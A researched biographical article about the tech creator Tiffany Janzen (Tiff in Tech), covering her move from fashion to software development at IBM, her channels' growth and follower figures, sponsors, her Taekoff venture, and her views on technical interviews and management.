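# Tiffany Janzen: from software developer to creator of Tiff in Tech

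## Education and work as a software developer

Tiffany Janzen is a software developer who came to programming from fashion and runs Tiff in Tech, a YouTube channel about technology and tech careers with companion accounts on Instagram and TikTok. The brand and its accounts also go by TiffinTech. Recent videos explain the hardware and engineering behind artificial intelligence and what they mean for jobs. Social Discovery's *Tiff In Tech*, a directory entry for the channel, lists 2026 titles such as *Why Every Company is Building Their Own AI Chips* and *3 Safe Tech Careers That Are Actually Dying*. CreatorDB's *Tiffintech* (2026), a profile from a company that tracks creators' audiences for advertisers, gives a combined following of 1.8 million across the three platforms. For part of the time that audience was growing, Janzen also worked as a developer at IBM, the American computing company.

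Most of the public detail about Janzen's education and early jobs comes from her interview in *What The Next 20 Million Devs Want*, an episode of Dev Interrupted, a podcast for people who manage software engineers. Conor Bronsdon, one of the podcast's hosts, spoke separately to Janzen and to Masha Zvereva, the founder of Stereotype Breakers, which publishes career resources for women in technology. The episode page has no date, but the episode was almost certainly recorded in the weeks before 7 April 2022, because Bronsdon promoted a conference to be held on 7 April and Janzen said the pandemic had begun about two years earlier.

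### From fashion school to a first developer job

Janzen told Bronsdon that she went to fashion school after high school and then lived and worked as a model in Hong Kong. She came back to Canada and went to university, this time "more for the graphic design side of things". In her last year, the university required her to take a very basic coding course. She said the class "opened up the floodgates", and that she found coding amazing and pursued it right away.

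Janzen therefore came to programming at the very end of an education in visual work, through a required class. She did not explain to Bronsdon how she got from one introductory class to being employable as a developer, and she mentioned no second degree or bootcamp (a short, intensive programming school). She has since called herself self-taught, as in the video *How I Became a Self-Taught Software Developer*, which was about three years old when it appeared in a July 2025 list of Tiff In Tech videos. The label fits her account of the university class if the class was as basic as she remembers and she learned the rest alone. She did part of that learning in public, since her first YouTube videos were coding tutorials that she made partly to find the gaps in her own knowledge.

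A second interview, Stereotype Breakers' *Transitioning to a Career in Tech*, has the same outline. It is an episode of Zvereva's own podcast, and its published summary is about a change of career after studying fashion. The newest episode in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Meaningful Conversations with Stereotype Breakers* dates from 6 July 2022, so the interview probably took place by then. It adds little confirmation, because both interviews are Janzen's own account, given at most a few months apart.

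Janzen did not tell Bronsdon the name of the fashion school or the university, or the years she attended them. She also did not say whether she completed the fashion course or what degree she took from the university. The YouTube channel's description and CreatorDB's profile do not provide these details either. Without a graduation year, there is no clear date from which to count her working life, which matters for the claims about experience below.

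Just as little is known about Janzen's first employer, which she called only "the company where I started" and contrasted with IBM, the bigger company she moved to. She did not say what it made, what she did there or how long she stayed.

Before her first technical interview, in which applicants solve programming problems in front of the employer's engineers, Janzen said she was so nervous that she sweated through her shirt and had to buy another. She told the story to make a point about shy candidates, and did not say which company was interviewing her or whether she got the job.

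The July 2025 list shows a video titled *Who is TiffinTech?* as six years old. YouTube rounds ages down to whole years, so the video went up between the summers of 2018 and 2019. According to its subtitle, it covers what Janzen did before coding. She was therefore presenting her career change as already in the past at least several months before she joined IBM.

### IBM

Janzen joined IBM around the spring of 2020. She described her early months there as "two years ago" and said she had started fully remote, which fits the first months of the pandemic. She was still working there when she spoke to Bronsdon, and could go into the office starting that week.

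Janzen worked on the consulting side of IBM, moving between projects for different clients, whereas a developer at a firm that sells its own software may work on the same product for years. At the time of the interview she was on a front-end project, programming the part of a website or application that users see and operate. Front-end work is also the branch of programming closest to graphic design, although Janzen did not make that connection herself.

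Janzen wanted to move to blockchain development, which involves building software around a shared record that many computers keep jointly and no single owner controls. IBM had many blockchain projects, and she had been messaging her manager to ask whether she could join one after taking some courses. She said the chance to change technologies was what she loved most about the role, though she acknowledged that some people hate working that way. It is unclear whether she ever got the blockchain work.

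When Janzen started at IBM, she worried about looking ignorant more than she now thinks she should have. For the first few months she put pressure on herself not to ask about anything she felt she should already know. Then she apologised to a senior developer, who was also her mentor, for asking a question. Janzen remembered only the gist of the reply, which was that people at every level ask questions and that she should make sure to ask them without apologising. She told Bronsdon that she now considered her belief that she shouldn't ask completely untrue, and that a developer who is stuck should message someone.

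Remote work probably made the problem harder. Janzen had only calls and messages, whereas a newcomer in an office can turn to the next desk or overhear a senior colleague asking something equally basic. Although people were tired of virtual lunches by 2022, she said that these and conversations about things outside work had helped, because people who know each other a little feel safer asking questions. The anecdote also explains why mentorship mattered so much to her when choosing an employer. She told Bronsdon that a company with no senior people to learn from would put her off. She says she started the channels because she had felt similarly overwhelmed and alone while changing careers.

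None of these sources gives the date Janzen left IBM, and the evidence allows only a wide range. She was there in spring 2022. By March 2025, she introduced herself in Tiffintech's YouTube description as "a tech founder and software developer" and named no employer.

The video titles from the years between offer hints about the date but do not settle it. One video, from between mid-2022 and mid-2023, is titled *A Day In The Life Of A Software Developer Advocate*. A developer advocate works for a technology company but spends much of the time explaining its tools to outside programmers through talks, videos and sample code. The job would have been a natural step for someone with Janzen's audience, but the title alone does not establish that she held it, or that the employer was IBM. Another video, from between mid-2023 and mid-2024, is titled *How I Study AI & ML With a Full Time Job*, which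 suggests that she still had full-time work then or had had it until recently. A third, from the same twelve months, is titled *How I Learned to Code*, and its subtitle runs from fashion through software development to founding her own company. The videos' ages are too coarse to show which of these last two came first.

### Years of experience

Janzen's description of herself on YouTube included "8+ years of industry experience" in both March and July 2025. In August 2026, CreatorDB credited her with more than a decade of experience.

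These two figures are compatible. Eight years before March 2025 is March 2017, so by her own count Janzen started work no later than that. Ten years before August 2026 is August 2016. A start in the spring or summer of 2016 fits both figures, even if "8+" meant fewer than nine. She may also have started earlier, because channel descriptions often go unchanged for a long time and the phrase may already have been out of date in 2025.

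A start in 2016 would leave about four years before IBM. Janzen mentioned only one earlier company to Bronsdon, but she was answering a question about trust within teams, so there may have been others. Spending four years in one or two early jobs would not be unusual. "Industry experience" could also include freelance or design work as well as employment as a developer. The figure is plausible, but it comes from Janzen herself, and no dated job from before 2020 is available to check it against.

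CreatorDB's profile wrongly places Janzen's decade of work as a developer and consultant "before building her creator career", citing her YouTube biography. *Who is TiffinTech?* was online by the summer of 2019, so ten years of prior work would put her first job in 2009 or earlier. She would then have had more than fifteen years of experience by March 2025, when she advertised only eight.

Her interview with Bronsdon also suggests that her two careers overlapped. Janzen and Zvereva were both working creators by then, and Bronsdon said Janzen had more than 200,000 followers on Instagram and 150,000 on YouTube while she was an IBM developer working on a client project. If the total of ten years is right, she pursued both careers for a large part of it.

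CreatorDB labels its biographical text as AI-assisted, and the same page contains another error. It claims that Janzen keeps her full name private, although Dev Interrupted had published it years before. The page's follower counts come from the platforms' own data and are more reliable than its biographical text. The description of Janzen as a "tech consultant" may only reflect her client work at IBM.

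### Study at Stanford

CreatorDB also reports that Janzen is "currently pursuing AI and machine learning studies at Stanford". Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The evidence for her studies is thin. CreatorDB traces the Stanford connection to Janzen's Instagram biography, which it describes as listing an AI and machine-learning "affiliation" with the university. CreatorDB names no degree, certificate or course, and gives no dates.

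A line like that in a biography could come from a student on a degree programme, someone working towards a professional certificate, or someone taking a single online class. These differ greatly in entry requirements and workload, but CreatorDB does not distinguish between them. It calls the affiliation a "credential" and places Janzen "inside the academic and research community". Both descriptions go well beyond anything it cites, because a person can take a university course without joining the university's researchers, and study still in progress is not yet a qualification.

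The evidence that Janzen studies AI is stronger than the evidence that she studies it at Stanford. Her video about studying AI alongside a full-time job dates from 2023 or 2024, so her interest goes back at least that far, and it fits the pattern of the blockchain courses she had planned at IBM. The video's title does not mention Stanford, and neither did her YouTube description in March 2025. She may have enrolled later, or she may have left it out. CreatorDB's account shows at most that by August 2026 Janzen was publicly linking her study of AI and machine learning to Stanford, but the nature of that link remains unspecified.

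## How the Tiff in Tech channels began and grew

Janzen started making YouTube videos while she was still learning to program. In the Dev Interrupted episode with Zvereva, she told Conor Bronsdon that her first video was a tutorial on building a to-do list in React, a JavaScript library for making user interfaces. A to-do list is a common beginner's project. It is small but still involves React's main job, which is to update the screen when data changes, such as when a user adds or deletes an item.

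Janzen made the early tutorials almost for herself, because she finds teaching one of the best ways to learn, though she wanted to share them too. Her own career change had been lonely, so she also wanted to give other people support, mentorship and a community online. Recording a React tutorial could help her learn, but her wish to support others explains why she went on to make videos about finding a job or choosing a course, which would have done little for her own coding.

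The notes to an episode of She's Interesting, a podcast about women entrepreneurs hosted by the marketer Rashel Hariri, give a third reason for creating the platform, which was to encourage women to go into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast She's Interesting with Rashel Hariri* dates the episode to 17 October 2023. The wording of this aim is the podcast's, and a podcast about women had good reason to stress it. Janzen did not mention women specifically when she explained her reasons to Bronsdon about 18 months earlier. She may have had the aim from the start, but the evidence is second-hand.

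CreatorDB described her audience in 2026 as heavily male and concentrated between the ages of 18 and 34, but it shows the percentages only to paying customers.

### When the channel began

The date of the React tutorial is uncertain. *Tiff In Tech YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), from vidIQ, a company that sells tools to YouTube creators, gives the account's join date as 13 March 2011. The channel cannot have really begun then, because React did not come out until 2013. People also open YouTube accounts just to subscribe to channels or leave comments.

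*Who is TiffinTech?*, the video about Janzen's life before coding, was online by the summer of 2019, so if the React tutorial really was her first video, she posted it before then. Her remark to Bronsdon that the tutorial was out of date, and that she should probably take it down, is weaker evidence of an early date. In February 2019 React's developers introduced a new way of writing components, the building blocks of a React page, and most later tutorials adopted it. A video from before that change would have looked old by 2022. But Janzen did not say what was out of date, and software tutorials age for many reasons.

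### Advice to new creators

When Bronsdon asked Janzen how other people should start making content, she said they should first know why they are doing it. Someone who wants to help or educate people will make different things from someone who wants to start a business or become famous. She also warned against waiting until the work is perfect. "You got to fail in public," she said, and she saw failure mostly as part of learning. Her own first video is a fair example, since she was half-inclined to delete it by the time her YouTube channel had more than 150,000 subscribers.

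Janzen liked to follow creators who were candid about their bad days as well as their successes, and she tried to be as candid with her own audience. She answered as many messages as she could, but found it "extraordinarily difficult".

The advice fits what Janzen did herself, but it is impossible to tell from her example how much it contributed to her channel's success. Podcasts seldom interview people who knew their reasons and started early but never found an audience.

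### Follower counts

Two podcast hosts and two audience trackers provide the main dated figures for the channels' growth.

| Date | YouTube | Instagram | TikTok | Combined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early spring 2022 (probable) | Over 150,000 | Over 200,000 | Not given | Not given | Bronsdon, in the episode with Janzen and Zvereva |
| 17 October 2023 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Over 800,000 | My Podcast Data |
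| 10 June 2025 | 512,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given | vidIQ |
| 20 August 2026 | 625,000 | 803,589 | 340,900 | 1,769,489 | CreatorDB |

Janzen's YouTube and Instagram figures both roughly quadrupled between the first row and the last. Instagram was larger at both dates, although CreatorDB calls YouTube her "primary platform". The combined figure for 2026 is the sum of the three accounts.

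According to the She's Interesting notes, Janzen was still balancing TiffinTech with full-time work in October 2023. The notes to the podcast's season finale, on 12 December 2023, call her a developer advocate, so her earlier video about a developer advocate's day probably described her own job.

The hosts' figures for Janzen's audience are imprecise. In WiFi HiFi's *Rashel Hariri*, an interview with the host of She's Interesting, Hariri put Janzen's community at "over 500K followers", compared with 800,000 in the notes to Hariri's own podcast. Hariri was already referring to Janzen as a past guest, so the lower figure does not simply date from before they met. It might cover only some of the accounts, or Hariri might have been remembering an old figure, though "over 500K" is also literally true of 800,000.

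Adding up Janzen's followers across platforms counts a person who follows her on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok three times. The overlap is unknown, so the number of separate people following her in August 2026 could be anywhere from 803,589, if everyone on the smaller platforms also followed her on Instagram, to 1,769,489, if nobody followed her on more than one platform. This range assumes that every account belonged to a real person with only one account per platform.

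### View counts

The She's Interesting notes also credit TiffinTech with 10 million views a month. Most of those views cannot have come from YouTube, unless the month was very unusual. By June 2025, vidIQ had counted 28.67 million views over the YouTube channel's lifetime, less than three months' worth at that rate. The channel had about 890,000 views in the 30 days to 10 June 2025.

Instagram and TikTok could plausibly account for the difference, because both show short clips to people who do not follow the creator. The notes do not include the month or a breakdown of the 10 million by platform. The figure may also come from a particularly good month.

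### How reliable the trackers are

The two trackers' YouTube counts can be used to check CreatorDB's growth figures. The channel grew from 512,000 subscribers on 10 June 2025 to 625,000 on 20 August 2026, a gain of about 113,000 in just over 14 months, or nearly 8,000 a month. YouTube rounds public subscriber counts of this size to the thousand, so the gain could be off by about a thousand.

CreatorDB, however, lists a gain of only 13,000 subscribers over the last 365 days. For that to be right, the channel must have had 612,000 subscribers by 20 August 2025. That would mean it gained 100,000 in the ten weeks after vidIQ's count, though it had gained only about 4,000 in the 30 days before the count.

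CreatorDB's gain for the last 90 days is also exactly 13,000. Its 90-day and 365-day gains also match on Instagram, at 44,000, and on TikTok, at 11,000. One account might stop growing for nine months, but all three are very unlikely to have stopped and then started growing again together. CreatorDB most likely has only about three months of usable history for these accounts and calculates the 365-day gain from the oldest count it holds. The axis on its growth chart goes back to August 2025, but the data may start later.

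This problem does not affect the current follower counts. The gains over 90 days or less are probably usable too. They suggest that YouTube growth was uneven in the summer of 2026, since 8,000 of the 13,000 new subscribers arrived in the last 30 days, including 5,000 in the last week.

Engagement figures, which are meant to measure how much an audience reacts to posts, are less reliable. CreatorDB gives the YouTube channel an engagement rate of 5.8%, against a category median of 1.5%. Fourteen months earlier, vidIQ gave the same channel a rate of 2.49% and marked it "Low". Neither company explains its formula on the page. One might divide likes and comments by views and the other by subscribers, which would produce very different rates for the same videos. Without the formulas, readers can't tell whether Janzen's viewers became more active or the trackers measured different things.

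### From coding tutorials to chips and robots

The channel began with programming tutorials and soon added career advice. Both appear in the July 2025 list of Tiff In Tech videos, although it covers only 36 of the channel's nearly 800 videos. Between mid-2020 and mid-2021, the list includes *How To Build A Website For Your Business Or Portfolio* and *How To Land Your First Tech Job With No Experience*. Over the following twelve months, it includes *Learn Python With Me In 2 days* alongside *The Best Free Coding Courses No One Is Talking About* and *What Are The Highest Paying IT Certifications?* By the spring of 2022, Janzen was describing her platform to Bronsdon as a place for technology news, updates and tips.

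Rankings and predictions are prominent among the titles from mid-2022 to mid-2023, such as *Top 10 Tech Jobs in 2023* and *10 Top Technologies You MUST Learn In 2023*. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, soon appeared too, in *Asking ChatGPT What Are Jobs Of The Future That Don't Exist Yet?!*

Janzen kept making coding videos but increasingly used AI tools for part of the work. On daily.dev, a site where developers share articles and videos, five of the eleven entries in *Best of Tiff In Tech 2024* are about building software with AI. In one, she used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, to make small programs that tidy a desktop and give screenshots descriptive names. In another, she tried to build a copy of the music service Spotify with Bolt, a tool that generates whole applications, and found that it still needed some manual guidance. She also made a version of the arcade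 game Frogger and a program that picks glasses to suit a person's face. Four more entries cover skills and courses, and the other two briefly explain web technology.

Only two of the nine entries in daily.dev's *Best of Tiff In Tech 2025* are coding projects. One program detects hand movements to track how much coffee and water a person drinks, and the other uses a webcam to detect a viewer's expression and plays music to match. Four entries are about valuable skills, including quantum computing, cybersecurity and systems thinking (understanding how a change in one part of a system affects the rest). Another covers AI that can interpret physical space or act in it through a robot, a subject that became more prominent on the channel the next year.

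Social Discovery's Tiff In Tech entry lists ten videos from 30 January to 20 May 2026, and none appears from its title to be a coding tutorial. *NVIDIA Blackwell & The 3nm Wall*, from February, and *The M5's Most Important Feature Isn't in Any Benchmark*, from April, are about chips. *The Real Reason Big Tech Is Going Nuclear*, from March, is about energy. Two April videos are about robots, and one of them features the factory for Neo, 1X's humanoid robot. The channel still offered career advice in the oldest of the ten, *3 Safe Tech Careers That Are Actually Dying*.

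The fall from five coding projects to two and then none slightly overstates the change, because the daily.dev lists are selections of popular videos, while Social Discovery lists the latest ones. The shift away from coding projects is still clear. A video about why technology companies are turning to nuclear power can interest people who have never programmed, whereas the React tutorial was for people who wanted to write React.

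CreatorDB's examples from her accounts cover topics even further from software. They include the launch of Vikram-1, a rocket built by the Indian company Skyroot Aerospace, and RISC-V, a chip design standard that manufacturers can use without paying licence fees.

### Length, pace and Talk Tech with Tiff

Janzen's full-length videos usually last around ten minutes. Those in the July 2025 list run from about 7 minutes to nearly 22, the longest being *Learn Python With Me In 2 days*. vidIQ gave an average of just under 13 minutes in June 2025, and Social Discovery gives an average of 11 minutes for twelve months running into 2026. Janzen also posts clips of under a minute, which often answer a single question, such as whether deleted files still exist on a computer. A few videos use other formats, including question-and-answer sessions, a tour of her desk and, in February 2026, an appearance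 by Phoebe Gates and Sophia Kianni, the founders of the shopping start-up Phia.

Estimates of how often Janzen posts differ widely. In June 2025, vidIQ put the rate at 1.25 videos a week, while CreatorDB estimates 2.1 YouTube posts a week. Social Discovery estimates one video every 12 days, which matches the ten dated videos it lists from 2026. Most of those went up on Fridays, one or two weeks apart, until the gaps lengthened to 20 days in late April and May.

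The short clips probably explain most of the difference between the two figures. Both could be right if CreatorDB counts the clips and Social Discovery does not. The clips would also help explain vidIQ's total of 788 videos, which would have taken about twelve years to make at 1.25 a week. CreatorDB's rates for Instagram and TikTok, 2.1 and 2.3 posts a week, are close to its YouTube rate, and the latest post on each was 13 days old when CreatorDB counted. Janzen may therefore be posting the same clips on more than one platform.

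CreatorDB also says Janzen hosts a show called Talk Tech with Tiff across YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, citing her Instagram biography for the name. The profile's AI-assisted text describes the show as a place for explaining why a technology matters in more depth than a headline allows, but gives no start date, episode list or guests. The name does not appear in any of the ten video titles from 2026 or in the July 2025 list. The show could be a separate series, or it could just as easily be a newer name for the explanatory videos Janzen was already making.

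## Sponsors, Taekoff, speaking and press

### How a technology channel earns money

YouTube runs advertisements on videos and pays the creator a share of the revenue. In a sponsorship, a company pays the creator directly for a segment of a video, or a whole video or post, usually one that shows its product. Creators can also earn affiliate commissions, which a seller pays when a viewer buys through the creator's link, and some sell memberships or courses. *Sponsor & Affiliate Protocols*, a policy page from another technology channel, Techlore, lists all of these among that channel's sources of income.

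Sponsorship gives a creator a reason to praise a product, so viewers need to know about it. The US Federal Trade Commission expects creators to disclose clearly when a company whose product they endorse has given them money, free goods or anything else of value. The disclosure should be in the video or post itself, because many viewers never look at a creator's profile. YouTube also requires creators to declare paid promotions, and labels the videos that contain them.

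Janzen has not published her income from any of these sources. In June 2025, vidIQ estimated that her YouTube channel earned between $4,400 and $13,200 a month. It converted 21,658 views on 10 June into $107 to $321, and 67,107 views on 30 May into $332 to $996. Both ranges work out at just under $5 to just under $15 per thousand views, so vidIQ was multiplying the view count by two fixed rates. The estimate is rough because Janzen posts both short clips and full-length videos, and short clips usually earn much less per view. It also leaves out sponsorship, which can pay a creator far more than advertising does.

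### Sponsors and technology companies

In her Tiffintech channel description, Janzen wrote that she was working with "the world's biggest tech companies", including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google. "Working with" could mean sponsored videos, event invitations or borrowed hardware. Potential sponsors read channel descriptions, so she had a commercial reason to list her best-known contacts.

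CreatorDB names five sponsors, none of them on Janzen's list: Adobe Firefly, an AI tool for making images and video; Incogni, which asks data brokers to delete people's personal information; Surfshark, which sells a virtual private network; JetBrains, which makes software for programmers; and Meter. The lists may differ because they cover different periods. Janzen's dates from March 2025 or earlier, while the oldest sponsored item on CreatorDB's page is from October 2025.

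CreatorDB calls the five sponsors it lists for Janzen "confirmed", but it does not link to the sponsored posts or explain how it confirmed them. The names come from the same AI-assisted text that misstates her career history. Adobe Firefly and Incogni have slightly better support, because another passage lists them as "adobefirefly" and "Incogni Inc.". These names look copied from a database of brand accounts. If so, CreatorDB had linked at least these two sponsors to particular posts.

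CreatorDB also lists five sponsored items by date, without brand names. Four were on YouTube (one in October 2025, one in January 2026 and two in April), and the fifth was on Instagram in July. The five items may not match the five sponsors one to one, because one company may have paid for several items and some of the sponsorships may be older than the list.

Social Discovery's Tiff In Tech entry lists three videos from April 2026, one about Apple's M5 chip and two about robots. If both of that month's sponsored YouTube items were full-length videos, at least two of these three had a sponsor. The sponsor may not have been the company in the title, since a video about a robot can include a segment promoting a privacy service. The April video about 1X's robot factory and the February one with Phia's founders probably both needed the companies' cooperation, but that isn't evidence that either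 company paid.

The same uncertainty applies to Janzen's coverage of NVIDIA. She made a video about its Blackwell chips in February 2026, and CreatorDB describes a post in which she presented NVIDIA's Jetson, a small computer for running AI without an internet connection, as a turning point for portable AI. She claimed a relationship with NVIDIA in her channel description, but only a disclosure on the Jetson post or a statement from NVIDIA could show whether the company paid for it.

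### The JetBrains video

JetBrains is the best-supported example of a company that may have paid for a video. In 2025 Janzen posted *I Built an App That Reads Your Emotions and Plays Music Automatically*, whose full title also names Junie, a JetBrains AI assistant that writes and edits code. According to the summary on daily.dev, Janzen used Junie to help build Mood DJ, which chooses music to suit a person's expression. The program uses OpenCV and MediaPipe, two free software libraries for analysing images and video. AI tools took over repetitive work and made it quick to try out ideas, according to the summary.

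This is a common form of sponsorship for a developer tool, because the audience sees the product used for a real task and the company's name is in the title. CreatorDB separately lists JetBrains as a sponsor. Together these make a paid partnership likely but do not confirm it. Janzen had already built projects with Cursor and Bolt in 2024, and programmers often name the tools they use without being paid to. The daily.dev summary has nothing about payment, and the video is too old to appear in CreatorDB's list of sponsored items. A paid-promotion label on the video or an announcement by JetBrains would settle the question.

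CreatorDB argues that Janzen's experience as a developer makes her attractive to sponsors. This is convincing for JetBrains, because she has to be able to use its product on camera. Her experience matters less for Surfshark, which sponsors creators on all sorts of subjects.

### Fee estimates

CreatorDB estimates Janzen's fee for a sponsored Instagram post at $12,000 to $28,000. This is a benchmark for American creators in her size category, which CreatorDB calls "Macro", rather than a record of what she has charged. The benchmark uses her combined following of 1.8 million, but her Instagram account has less than half that many followers, so a fee based on her Instagram audience alone might be lower.

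Real fees also depend on terms that a benchmark does not account for, such as whether the company may reuse the post in its own advertising or whether the creator must turn down competitors for a time. CreatorDB sells access to more detailed rates and runs an agency that organises campaigns with creators, so its page is partly a sales pitch to advertisers. Only one of the five listed items was on Instagram, so multiplying the estimate by five would not give a year's sponsorship income.

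### Taekoff

Janzen also says in her channel description that she founded Taekoff, which she calls "a community-based subscription platform" where professionals can advance their careers by networking and learning from industry leaders. She does not give the subscription price, the number of members or the names of the leaders.

A membership business suits a creator who depends on sponsors. Techlore considers its members' support the basis of its independence, because the money is regular and makes it easier to refuse unsuitable sponsors. Taekoff could do the same for Janzen if enough people joined. It is also close to her original aim of offering mentorship and community, although people now have to pay for it.

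Taekoff's launch date is uncertain. Janzen was calling it "new" by March 2025, and the channel still described it that way that June. Her video about going from fashion to founding her own company dates from between mid-2023 and mid-2024, but it doesn't establish an earlier launch because the company in the title could be TiffinTech. Dev Interrupted had already listed her as "Founder at TiffinTech" in 2022.

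It is also unclear whether Taekoff is still running. CreatorDB's August 2026 profile, which draws on Janzen's YouTube and Instagram biographies, does not mention it. According to the profile, the YouTube biography describes more than a decade of work as a developer and consultant. The 2025 version had "8+ years" and called her a founder. If CreatorDB reported the biography accurately, Janzen had rewritten it by then and may have dropped Taekoff. Taekoff's absence from the profile is only a weak sign that the business had closed, since CreatorDB may have left it out.

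### INTERACT

Janzen's one known conference booking was for INTERACT, an event for leaders of software teams. The organiser, LinearB, sells software to such teams and produces the podcast Dev Interrupted. Bronsdon announced on the podcast that Janzen and Zvereva would appear at INTERACT on 7 April alongside more than 1,000 engineering leaders.

Bronsdon did not mention the year, but a June 2022 episode of Dev Interrupted, *The Best Solution to Burnout We’ve Ever Heard*, presents a panel from "April's Interact conference". The panellists were engineering executives from Slack, Netlify and Ambassador Labs. Janzen would have brought a different perspective, as a working developer with many followers who were just starting their careers.

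The April event may have been online. In *The Best Solution to Burnout We've Ever Heard*, Dan Lines (2022) promoted the next INTERACT, that October, as free and virtual, and LinearB later put conference sessions on YouTube. Janzen's session is harder to identify. The July 2025 list of Tiff In Tech videos includes *Questions for Engineering Leaders with TiffinTech*, a clip of under five minutes from Dev Interrupted's channel. The title suits the conference, but the clip went up between the summers of 2022 and 2023, so it could come from the October event or be unrelated to INTERACT.

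Janzen has probably given other talks in her later job as a developer advocate.

### Views on hiring and management

Janzen and Zvereva gave their Dev Interrupted interviews when employers were competing hard for developers. Bronsdon asked how companies could recruit and keep the next 20 million developers, and Janzen answered mostly from her own experience.

Janzen said she would happily never do another technical interview. She doubted that they reliably show skill, because even an excellent senior developer can be rusty at algorithm puzzles without recent practice. But she thought an interview could be useful if it was "a two-way street". If she got stuck and asked a question, she wanted the interviewers to work through the problem with her, and she took it as a bad sign if they shut the conversation down. In one interview she struggled to finish the problem, but she and the interviewers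 had a good discussion of possible solutions and the reasons for choosing each. She felt the discussion showed her how the company's employees communicated and showed the interviewers how she thought.

Janzen also worried about shy candidates. She said so many jobs come through networking that companies miss capable people who dislike it. Those people may also do badly in the interview, because nerves affect even outgoing candidates. She told Bronsdon she had no solution.

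Her two concerns are in tension, because an interview that depends on good conversation can favour confident talkers, who are the people networking already helps. A company could reduce this advantage by having interviewers offer help without being asked and judge everyone's reasoning against the same criteria. Janzen did not propose either step, though the first fits her wish for interviewers to solve the problem with the candidate.

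Zvereva pointed out that companies also lose good applicants by requiring degrees, which can exclude self-taught developers, and by running long processes with little communication, which discourage people who have already given up hours of their time. She liked Google's process because one person stayed in contact with her throughout. Giving each applicant a single contact is a more practical suggestion than anything Janzen offered on recruitment, and it might also help shy candidates.

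Janzen also paid attention to how interviewers treated each other. She disliked teams that seemed interested only in business and liked it when a company showed her around the office and introduced her to people. She saw mentorship as career advice as well as technical help.

Janzen recommended flexible working and chances to learn new technologies as ways to keep developers after hiring them. She acknowledged that flexibility is hard to get right because people's needs differ. She also saw a drawback to discussing her own arrangements online, since viewers might start wanting a freedom that their employers did not offer. Zvereva, who had been interviewing women developers, also emphasized learning, and said that everyday growth was almost more important to them than a product's long-term vision.

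Both women wanted managers to be open about their weaknesses. Janzen said that hearing managers talk about their failures and doubts made it easier for her to be honest too. She respected leaders who still did some hands-on work and made time for their staff, even if only at a group lunch. She quickly lost respect for those who cut off communication. Zvereva agreed that leaders should admit what they do not know, but said they also need to demonstrate their expertise.

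The advice is sensible, but it reflects the preferences of two people and the developers they had spoken to. It also comes from a time when unhappy developers could easily find another job. Large layoffs at technology companies began later in 2022, and employers with plenty of applicants have less reason to offer flexibility. They still have reason to make sure developers can ask colleagues for help, because a developer who hides a problem can delay everyone else's work.

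### Podcasts and press

Coverage of Janzen consists mainly of audience trackers and three podcasts on which she told her own story. There is no known profile of her by a newspaper, a magazine, a university or IBM. Dev Interrupted had her on as a developer who could explain to managers what other developers expect. Stereotype Breakers focused on her career change, including the difficulties she had faced and what she would do differently. She's Interesting, Rashel Hariri's podcast, featured her in October 2023 as one of its women entrepreneurs.

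WiFi HiFi's interview with Hariri mentioned Janzen only in passing. Sometime between mid-2021 and mid-2022, the YouTube channel Fastware responded to her "harsh truths about programming" with an 11-minute video that added to them.
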